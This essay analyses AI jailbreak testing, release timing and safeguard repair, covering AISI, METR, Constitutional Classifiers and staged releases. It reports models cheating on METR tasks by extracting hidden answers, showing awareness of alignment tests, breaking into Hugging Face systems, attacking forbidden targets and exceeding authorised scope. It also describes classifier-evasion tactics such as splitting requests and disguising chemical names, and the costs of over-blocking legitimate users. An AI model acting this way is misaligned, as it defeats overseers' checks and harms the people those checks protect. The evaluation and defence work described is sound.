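A few more weeks of the same testing would probably not have kept Fable 5 online. The testers were mainly looking for universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic regarded Amazon's technique as minor. If the testers had found it before launch, the company might well have recorded it as acceptable and released the model. Anthropic did release the model after AISI had found a jailbreak that worked on agent tasks and looks at least as serious.

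Longer testing also can't remove every minor jailbreak. Suppose that outsiders would find ten of them, on average, in a model's first three days. The chance that they would find none is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. If extra testing removed half of these jailbreaks, the chance would still be below 1%. To raise it to 50%, testers would have to remove about 93% of them.

A longer testing period before release could have helped if Anthropic and the government had used it to agree on which findings were serious. Amazon reported its technique about two and a half days after the public release, though its researchers may have had access earlier. The repair and the government's approval took 18 days. If Amazon had reported the same finding privately in May and both sides had decided that it needed fixing, Anthropic could have trained the classifier before launch and avoided the shutdown. That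 would have depended more on the right tester and an agreed standard than on thousands of extra hours of testing.

A month later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 without a similar shutdown, although AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. This suggests that the seriousness of a jailbreak didn't decide whether a model was shut down. Officials may have considered Mythos more dangerous than its rivals. The long-running conflict between Anthropic and the administration, which Axios describes as part of the background, may also have played a role.

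After the shutdown, Anthropic promised US government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, which would let the two sides argue about a jailbreak before customers depend on the model. But it gave Britain's AISI less access than before, with no pre-release access to Mythos 5.1 in September, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, even though AISI had needed only hours to find a way into Fable 5.

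## Whether faster releases have shortened testing

AISI, one of the most successful outside teams, had no chance to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. More often, testers complain that they had some time but too little. The best-known such complaint concerns OpenAI.

### Days for o3, six months for GPT-4

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that people assessing OpenAI's new models had recently had only days to do it, while testers of GPT-4, released in March 2023, had six months. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, and one of them called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and other outlets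 repeated the claim, but they all relied on the Financial Times report, so they don't independently confirm it.

OpenAI was about to release o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper's sources said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. They also said that tests were less thorough and that there were too few resources.

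One complaint concerned testing for misuse, such as making biological weapons. OpenAI had committed to tests in which it trains a copy of a model further to see how much it could help someone determined to misuse it. These tests require a custom dataset, outside experts and another training run, so they are hard to fit into a few days. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, supports this, since The Decoder found that its only such result was for GPT-4o. Four months after the Financial Times report, OpenAI did run such a test on the larger of its open-weight models.

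Another complaint was that testers often received a checkpoint instead of the finished model, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that these checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That is easier to believe for tests of knowledge than for tests of refusals. A late checkpoint will probably get much the same result as the final model on a test of its knowledge of viruses, but its refusals may still be changing when testers get their copy.

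OpenAI defended the shorter schedule by saying that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard existed for tests such as the extra training, and that it documented its own methods openly.

The sources were anonymous, and "six months" and "days" may not be directly comparable. Six months could be the whole period from the first outside access to GPT-4 until its launch, while a few days could be one group's share of a longer programme. Still, eight sources is a lot for a story like this, and OpenAI explained the shorter schedule more than it disputed it.

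The testimony is mainly about tests for dangerous abilities, not jailbreaks. A developer that rushes the tests for dangerous abilities may not realise that a model needs strong safeguards, but this doesn't by itself make the model easier to jailbreak.

### Seven weeks at the top

Competition has become faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the highest score for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay since GPT-4's, at just over three months.

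Six months is more than three times as long as the typical lead. A developer that finished the world's best model today and then tested it for six months would probably launch it behind several rivals. If every developer waited six months, the order would stay the same, but no developer can count on the others to wait. Armstrong and colleagues describe this incentive to cut corners in their model of a race.

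A short lead doesn't prove that testing is short. If four developers each release a model every 28 weeks, evenly spaced, and each new model takes the lead, the lead changes every seven weeks, although each developer could spend 20 weeks testing. The lead would change just as often with two developers that each release a model every 14 weeks, but they would have much less time to test. Distinguishing these cases requires the dates on which testers got access.

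### What system cards say about access

System cards and testers' own reports are the main public record of those dates, but few give the number of days testers had. OpenAI (2025) reported in the GPT-4.5 system card that METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, had seven days with an earlier checkpoint. Several cards mention Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, but don't state how long it had access.

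| Model | Tester | Length of access | Version tested | Production safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | Not stated |
| o3, April 2025 | Testers in the Financial Times report | Days, for some less than a week | Checkpoints, in at least some cases | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated | Checkpoint representative of the final model | Not stated |
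| GPT-5.5, 2026 | AISI | Not stated | Pre-release safeguards, final version not verified | Yes |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | US government, AISI, private organisations, Anthropic's own teams | The final weeks before launch | Not stated | Yes |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Four private organisations | 36 days | Safeguards that changed during testing | Yes |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | AISI | Several rounds, length not stated | Safeguards that changed between rounds | Yes |
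| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | Not stated | Two pre-release checkpoints and a variant | No biological content filters |

Only two of these rows give an exact number of days, and they don't form a trend, because METR was measuring what GPT-4.5 could do, while the private organisations were attacking the safeguards of GPT-5.6. The fivefold increase between the two figures, from early 2025 to mid-2026, therefore doesn't contradict the Financial Times's account of shrinking testing windows.

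The figure of 36 days may also be too high, because it counts to the date of the full system card, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 as a preview. OpenAI wrote in the preview's system card that it was still testing the safeguards during that period. METR's evaluation of Sol is dated 26 June. If the preview began that day, the private organisations had 23 days before the first users got access.

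There is even less evidence about other developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three, all of Chinese models, without the companies' involvement. The list includes no models from Google or xAI, and it doesn't give the length of METR's access to any model. So the evidence that testing has shrunk comes mostly from OpenAI, and there mostly from comparing GPT-4 with models from about two years later.

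The GPT-4.5 card also describes a lighter test. OpenAI reused two collections of attacks from recent red teaming of other systems instead of having people attack GPT-4.5 directly. OpenAI said the collections were still informative because models continued to do badly on them. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers to 51% of the attacks in the first collection and 46% in the second. o3-mini scored only 26% on the first because OpenAI had built that collection from attacks on o3-mini. Like other fixed sets of attacks, these collections will miss most weaknesses that only the new model has.

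### More testing in fewer days

A shorter testing period can still include more testing. A larger team can fit the same number of hours into fewer days, and automated search tries attacks that no human team would have time for.

Some methods also use computation to predict changes that a developer would otherwise discover only after weeks of real use. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI took a sample of real conversations that users had held with GPT-5.5 and had Sol write a new final reply to each. An automatic grader then estimated how often Sol's replies would break the rules. The test predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. When OpenAI used the same method on GPT-5.5, the predicted rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. But ordinary conversations contain few expert attacks, so developers can learn little about jailbreaks this way.

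Outside testers can save time by checking the developer's results instead of producing all their own. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI gave METR some of its internal scores, and METR ran quick experiments whose results seemed consistent with them. METR considers this approach promising, but it works only if the developer ran the right tests.

Extra people and computers don't help as much with repairs. Suppose it takes five days for testers to find a jailbreak, the developer to change the safeguards, and the testers to get the new version. A seven-day window allows one full round of this, 36 days allow seven, and six months allow 36. Twice as many testers would find more in each round but wouldn't add any rounds. The length of the testing window therefore matters more for a developer that intends to fix what testers find than for one that only wants to measure its model.

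A few more days might have been enough to fix the configuration problem that kept AISI from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards. OpenAI says these safeguards blocked every verified, high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside testers. Only AISI or a similar team could have determined before launch whether the safeguards also blocked other attacks of the kind AISI had found.

More testing time would not solve other problems. METR tried to estimate the length of software task at which Sol succeeds half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated on many tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Another month with the same tasks wouldn't have settled which figure was more accurate,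 because METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 22.1% of Apollo's samples from GPT-5.5, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that it might be in an alignment test, up from 17.3% for a GPT-5.4 checkpoint. After testing o3, METR warned that ordinary test set-ups might miss a model that hides its abilities, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*. METR thinks testers need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, and they don't get that access in a normal evaluation before release.

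### Releases held back

Developers have sometimes delayed a model on safety grounds despite competition. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, R&D World reported. The company released Fable 5 two months later.

GPT-6 Astra is the most detailed case. OpenAI slowed its release to add safety testing after concluding that the model's hacking ability might reach the "critical" level in the company's risk framework, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A separate event also caused delays. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had jailbroken the agents. OpenAI then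 paused some of its training, including some for Astra, for two weeks while it improved the isolation of its training systems and expanded its monitoring.

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

| What the developer held back | For how long | Main concern |
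|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | No general release | Misuse of its hacking ability |
| Some OpenAI training, including some for Astra | Two weeks | The model's own conduct |
| Larger training runs for later versions of Astra | Until 28 August 2026 | The model's own conduct |
| Parts of Astra's development and release | Several weeks | Both misuse and the model's own conduct |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release dropped | The model's own conduct |

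Time spent testing a model's conduct doesn't count as jailbreak testing. In one test after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted easier, forbidden targets in the surrounding software. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the forbidden targets in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that these results are limited evidence about other situations. They are even weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because a model that never attacks a forbidden target on its own might still do so when a user tricks it.

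OpenAI doesn't say how much of Astra's delay went into safeguards against misuse, so outsiders can't tell how much extra jailbreak testing the delay allowed. OpenAI did use the time to test the safeguards with a new round of attacks. All these cases involve models with exceptional hacking ability or an incident that embarrassed the developer. They show that developers will give up some speed when the danger is obvious, but they aren't evidence that an ordinary release gets more testing than it did in 2023.

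### Whether shorter testing causes jailbreaks

Launch-day jailbreaks do not seem to be mainly a result of short testing. GPT-4 was tested for six months, yet WIRED reported in April 2023 that Alex Polyakov, head of the security firm Adversa AI, had needed only a couple of hours to break it. GPT-4 was no better protected from a quick first jailbreak than GPT-5 was in August 2025.

This comparison rules out the simplest version of the argument, that enough months of testing will prevent a quick first jailbreak. The six months may still have made GPT-4 harder to break or its answers less dangerous, since Polyakov's examples, which included offensive statements and phishing emails, were fairly mild.

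Later models complicate the comparison further because they had better safeguards as well as less testing time. AISI's search for a biological jailbreak took about 40 times as long on the later of its two unnamed models, in a period when, according to the Financial Times, testing at OpenAI was getting shorter. Comparing only testing time and resistance to jailbreaks could therefore make it appear that less testing makes models safer.

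Goel and Okumoto's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose an older model starts with 100 flaws, testers find about 1% of the remaining flaws each day, and the developer fixes whatever they find. After 180 days, about 17 flaws are left. A newer model has better safeguards and starts with 20 flaws, but gets just 36 days of testing, which leaves about 14. The newer model is slightly safer despite getting a fifth of the testing time. With 180 days, however, it would have had about three flaws left, so the shorter testing period accounts for most of its remaining flaws.

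A developer may also test a model for longer because it is more dangerous, as OpenAI did with Astra. If developers test their most capable models the longest, and attackers try hardest to break those same models, longer testing could be associated with more serious jailbreaks even if it makes models safer.

Public attention distorts the comparison too, since far more people attacked new models in 2025 than in early 2023.

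As with GPT-5.2, OpenAI knew about a weakness in GPT-4.5 before launching it. The system card gives StrongReject scores for the tenth of known jailbreak techniques that work best against each request. GPT-4.5 scored 0.34 out of 1, slightly below GPT-4o's 0.37 and far below o1's 0.87. It scored 0.99 on another set of jailbreaks, written by people during earlier red teaming. Seven days may have been too few for METR's purposes, but a longer window wouldn't have told OpenAI anything new about this weakness.

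No published dataset appears to link the length of testing to the number of flaws that testers missed. Building one would require knowing when each team got access, how many hours it worked and which version it attacked. Every model would also have to be attacked with equal effort after release. The exact length of testing is on record in only a handful of cases, so even a strong effect of testing time would be impossible to separate from improvements in safeguards.

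A developer could learn much of this from a single release by plotting its testers' discoveries by date. If a team found ten jailbreaks in the first week and one in the fifth, another month of testing would probably have added little. If it was still finding two or three a week at launch, testing ended while it was still productive. This method avoids comparing different models, but the developer would have to allow for changes in the number of testers and in the safeguards. OpenAI must have the dates of the private organisations' findings on GPT-5.6, but it has published only that it dealt with all the findings.

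The closest public evidence comes from AISI's work on GPT-5.6. AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks in the last round of testing, so longer testing would almost certainly have found more.

### Rules on testing time and outside access

When the Financial Times report appeared, no binding rules in Britain or the United States covered this kind of testing. Developers had voluntarily committed to letting government institutes run some tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

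Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing such as red teaming. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. The Act itself sets no minimum number of days for testing.

In the United States, states have legislated first. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments for a new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part. It does not require developers to give those evaluators a set amount of time. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

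Testers also need permission to publish. METR evaluated Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says that they checked only for confidential information and that none of its conclusions changed. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR cautions against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

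Developers could easily satisfy a legal minimum testing period of, say, 30 days without improving testing much. A developer could give testers an early checkpoint on the first day and change the safeguards on the twenty-ninth, leaving one day to test the version it releases. The rule would work better if the 30 days restarted after any major change, although developers might then delay useful repairs until after launch. Publishing the dates of access, the versions tested and when testers found each serious flaw would take developers little effort. Requiring them to do so would, within a few years, supply the data needed to judge whether a minimum is worthwhile.

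## Repairing flaws after release and releasing in stages

However long a developer tests a language model, it will still have some undiscovered flaws when it is released. In Goel and Okumoto's mathematical model, cheap repair justifies an earlier release, because each flaw then does harm for a shorter time. But this assumes that the repair works, and some repairs block little more than the attack that prompted them.

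### Four kinds of repair

| Repair | Rough speed | What it covers | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Weeks to months | Sometimes attacks unlike those used in training | Other behaviour may change |
| Updating a classifier | Days to weeks | The reported attack and close variants | More harmless requests blocked |
| Restricting an account | Minutes to days after detection | One user, whatever the technique | Some legitimate users lose access |
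| Withdrawing the model | Hours | Every attack | Everyone loses access |

Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within five hours of the government's order, but the new classifier and official approval took another 18 days. Retraining usually takes longer, because the developer has to check that the model hasn't become worse at something else. OpenAI's customers got much stronger refusals with GPT-6 Astra, which came out eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol.

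Short of banning a suspicious account, OpenAI can monitor it more closely, block more of its requests, or remove its access to only the most sensitive abilities. Companies that build apps on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one abuser without shutting down the whole app. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of risky requests from users it has flagged. These measures can work even when nobody understands the jailbreak, but a banned attacker may open another account.

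Some jailbreaks cannot be repaired quickly. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, reviewers can raise a jailbreak's rating if it exploits a fundamental ability of the model and would take a long time to patch.

### Learning from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should stop relying on a perfect defence, since attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release. A developer could instead watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears. The researchers tested how far such a quick repair generalises.

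Peng and colleagues gave their defences one successful example from each of six kinds of attack. A language model summarised the strategy behind each example, then made 1,000 attempts per strategy to write imitations that asked for other harmful things. The researchers trained an open-weight safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, on the imitations and on harmless prompts. They set its threshold so that it would refuse about as many harmless prompts as before.

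This repair cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by an average of 99.6% across three models. It cut the success rate of altered versions, such as a request in a different code, by 93.6%. The average success rate over both sets of attacks after the repair was about 1.3% with the imitations, compared with 12% without them. Another method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, worked well against the same kinds of attack but much worse against altered versions.

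After a 93.6% reduction, an attacker may still succeed by trying repeatedly. If an altered attack worked half the time before the repair, it would work 3.2% of the time afterwards, and ten independent tries would give a 28% chance of at least one success. The original attack would have only a 2% chance in ten tries.

Real attackers would probably do better than that, because Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance instead of studying the repaired classifier and designing attacks to beat it. The experiment also counted examples and didn't measure how long a company would take to collect them, retrain a classifier and put it into service.

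Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the fact, but finding the jailbreak may take longer than repairing it. If attackers use one for 30 days before the developer notices, and the repair takes two days, then halving the repair time shortens the exposure by only 3%. Finding the jailbreak a week earlier shortens it by 22%. Reports from outsiders help developers find jailbreaks sooner. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic asked people to report universal jailbreaks for biological threats that they see on social media and other public forums.

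Rapid response also depends on the first few failures being tolerable, so it suits attacks that take hundreds of exchanges better than attacks in which a single answer could do serious damage.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that a developer can adapt to new dangers fairly easily. The method starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of requests and answers based on the list, and software then translates and rewords them and adds known jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. To cover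 a new danger, the developer edits the list and generates new training data.

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to use a single technique to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying over two months, or possibly as few as 3,200. No submission got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

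However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have sold it. Sharma and colleagues then built a less strict version for chemical weapons. In automated tests using kinds of attack excluded from training, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. This version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. The bounty hunters attacked only the prototype, so neither system was shown to both resist human attackers and keep refusals acceptably low.

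In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration with eight questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people held more than 300,000 chats. Four teams answered all eight questions and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another a nearly universal one, and the other two combined several narrower ones. If the demonstration used less strict classifiers than the prototype, that would help explain why teams succeeded within a week.

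Willison criticised the bounty for setting a single universal jailbreak as its goal, because a technique that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues justify the focus on universal jailbreaks by arguing that making a weapon takes many steps. Their simplified model gives an attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on the most successful participant. For a ten-step process, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. But the calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard. An attacker who gets six answers from the model might find the other four in a library, and in that case Willison's objection is a good one.

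The bounty also revealed a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. This flaw was unrelated to the classifiers' judgement and, unlike most jailbreaks, could be fixed like an ordinary software bug.

### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that later tests found 13 high-risk jailbreaks of the earlier design. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours to find.

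Some of these attacks split a forbidden request into pieces and scattered them through harmless text. Others had the model disguise its answer, for instance by using innocent names for chemicals. The output classifier processed only the answer, so it couldn't identify what the names stood for. The disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA's science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

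Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. To reduce computation, they then had a smaller classifier screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. In the final version, a simple probe does the screening and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The probe uses the internal activity the model already produces as it writes, so it adds almost no computation.

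| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Computing cost relative to earlier design | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the newer design uses less compute. The earlier design added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model. The newer one adds 3.5% as much, or about 0.8%, which is close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports in *Next generation constitutional classifiers*.

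The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. Testers found 8 in 993,000 queries across the three newer systems, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in their favour a little under 5% of the time. The questions and prizes also changed between tests. The new design is probably more robust, but the table can't show by how much.

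Anthropic reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the original version to 0.05% in the final one. The drop is only about a third if the final version is compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the earlier design, for which they report 0.073%. The 0.38% figure also came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it is based on about 19 extra refusals.

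No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. About 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version produced no known universal jailbreak, but that result may also depend on who was attacking. The closest independent check is FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison, which found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although Anthropic may have been using different classifiers by then.

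### Jailbreaks that come back

Repaired jailbreaks can return in a different form. Replacing dangerous words with harmless ones was among the most successful strategies in the public demonstration of February 2025, according to HackerOne. It still worked in the later tests that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Training the old output classifier on more examples would have had limited effect, because a disguised answer can look completely harmless when read without the request. A change of design addressed the cause, but this takes far longer than adding examples.

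AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after each round of OpenAI's repairs. This may be another case of repairs being too narrow to stop altered versions of an attack, or there may have been many unrelated jailbreaks left to find. Outsiders can't tell which because the attacks are secret.

A repair can also be lost when a developer moves to a new model. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model if they read its internal activity, because the patterns of activity differ between models. A standalone classifier that reads only text is easier to carry over. A jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without modification, which a routine retest would have caught.

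OpenAI ran such retests on Astra. Other developers could do the same with little effort by saving every jailbreak they have repaired, generating imitations as Peng and colleagues did, and running the whole collection on each new model. AISI couldn't verify the final repair to GPT-5.5, so even retesting the one reported jailbreak would have been useful.

### Who pays for over-blocking

An overall refusal rate of 0.05% can mean a much higher rate for some users, because refusals aren't spread evenly. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more for chemistry questions than for other traffic, and in Cunningham and colleagues' tests the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the ordinary classifiers did. Suppose one request in 200 concerns advanced chemistry or biology, and all the mistaken refusals fall on those. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean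 that the system refuses one in ten of these scientific requests, while users with other requests see no mistaken refusals.

OpenAI estimates that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity, but it hasn't published how much of that activity was actually harmful. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 100 requests a day and the new ones block 1,000. If users send only 200 harmful requests a day, at least 800 of the blocked requests are harmless.

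The drawbacks also depend on how people use the model. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked request on a less capable model, which is fine for a simple bug but not for a security engineer who needs the stronger model. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. If the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task, a ChatGPT or Codex user may be able to review the action and continue, but the task stops for a company that accesses Astra through its own software.

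OpenAI also says that the Astra model itself unnecessarily refuses fewer requests than Sol and handles unsafe requests better. Users may still be interrupted more often, because the classifiers and monitors around the model also block requests. In SecureBio's test of the complete system, for example, Astra answered slightly fewer of the harmless biology requests than Sol.

Over-blocking mostly protects potential victims, who may never have used the model and don't know that a classifier helped them. But blocked customers complain or leave, so a developer hears much more about mistaken refusals than about attacks it prevented, and has a commercial reason to loosen its safeguards over time. Loosening them may still be right. When Anthropic again let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, the change probably helped far more defenders than attackers.

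### Open-weight models

Most of these repairs depend on the developer running the model, so the developer can't apply them to downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The developer can release a corrected version, but an attacker has no reason to install it.

Suppose a jailbreak leads to ten harmful uses a day. If the developer of a hosted model finds and repairs it in five days, there will be 50 harmful uses, compared with 7,300 if it works on an open-weight model that attackers keep for two years. This calculation understates the risk of open weights, because users can also remove the model's refusals and then need no jailbreak.

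Companies that run open-weight models can still repair their own services. Two of the three models that Peng and colleagues defended were open-weight, and so was the classifier they retrained. A hospital or bank could defend the model it hosts in the same way. This would help protect it against misuse by its own users, but it wouldn't stop someone from misusing a copy of the model at home.

The maker of an open-weight model therefore has to do nearly all its safety work before release. That mainly means measuring what the model can do when it doesn't refuse any requests, as OpenAI did in 2025, and withholding the weights if those capabilities are dangerous. A maker could also offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights some months later, so that it sees how people misuse the model while it can still decide not to publish them.

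### A small audience first

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users and widens access later. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 while outside testers were still attacking its safeguards, then launched it fully on 9 July 2026. With Astra, OpenAI instead restricted a particular ability, advanced cybersecurity work, to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic was stricter still, releasing Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and Fable 5 to everyone else.

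These arrangements reduce the harm an undiscovered flaw can do, because fewer people can exploit it and the developer knows who they are. They also give defenders a head start, but they are a poor way to find jailbreaks. Mythos 5's partners had little reason to attack Fable 5's classifiers, since they already had a version with fewer safeguards. Their work could show Anthropic what the model could do, but not whether an ordinary customer could get round the restrictions.

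A small audience will also miss rare problems. If 1,000 preview users each send 20 requests a day for two weeks, they send 280,000 requests in total. A failure that happens once in a million requests has about a 24% chance of appearing during the preview. After a public launch with ten million requests a day, it would appear about ten times a day.

Developers can get some of the benefits of mass use without a mass release. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final classifier on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where a new system makes decisions that don't affect users. This is a good way to measure over-blocking before users experience it. It can't show how attackers would adapt, because they never see the new classifier's decisions.

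A public contest can supply some of the outside ideas that a vetted group of testers lacks. In a 2025 demonstration, Anthropic offered $55,000 in prizes and had hundreds of people attack its classifiers, without giving the public a more dangerous model. A developer could run a similar contest during a preview by placing the new safeguards around an older model. The results wouldn't transfer perfectly to the new model, particularly for probes that depend on the new model's internal activity.

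### Who gets through the vetting

Vetting tends to favour large, established organisations, which can easily prove who they are and why they want access. OpenAI's biology programme accepts only organisations, and considers their institutional verification, intended use and monitoring of staff. An independent biologist or a three-person company may have equally good reasons for wanting access but much less paperwork. Individuals can verify their identity and apply to OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, but the company is also restricting access in what it calls high-risk jurisdictions, where a legitimate defender may need help more than a bank in New York does.

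Early access also gives a security firm a commercial advantage. If it can use the strongest model three months earlier than its competitors, it can find more vulnerabilities than they do and win their customers. The developer chooses which firms get early access, and may also be a chosen firm's supplier, investor or business partner.

Still, releasing a dangerous ability to everyone at once would hardly be fairer to the people it might harm. The objection applies better to how developers choose the first users. They could publish their criteria, reserve places for small teams and for volunteers who maintain widely used free software, and let rejected applicants appeal. Including the volunteers is especially important because a flaw in their code can affect thousands of companies, and few volunteers have a legal department to help them apply.
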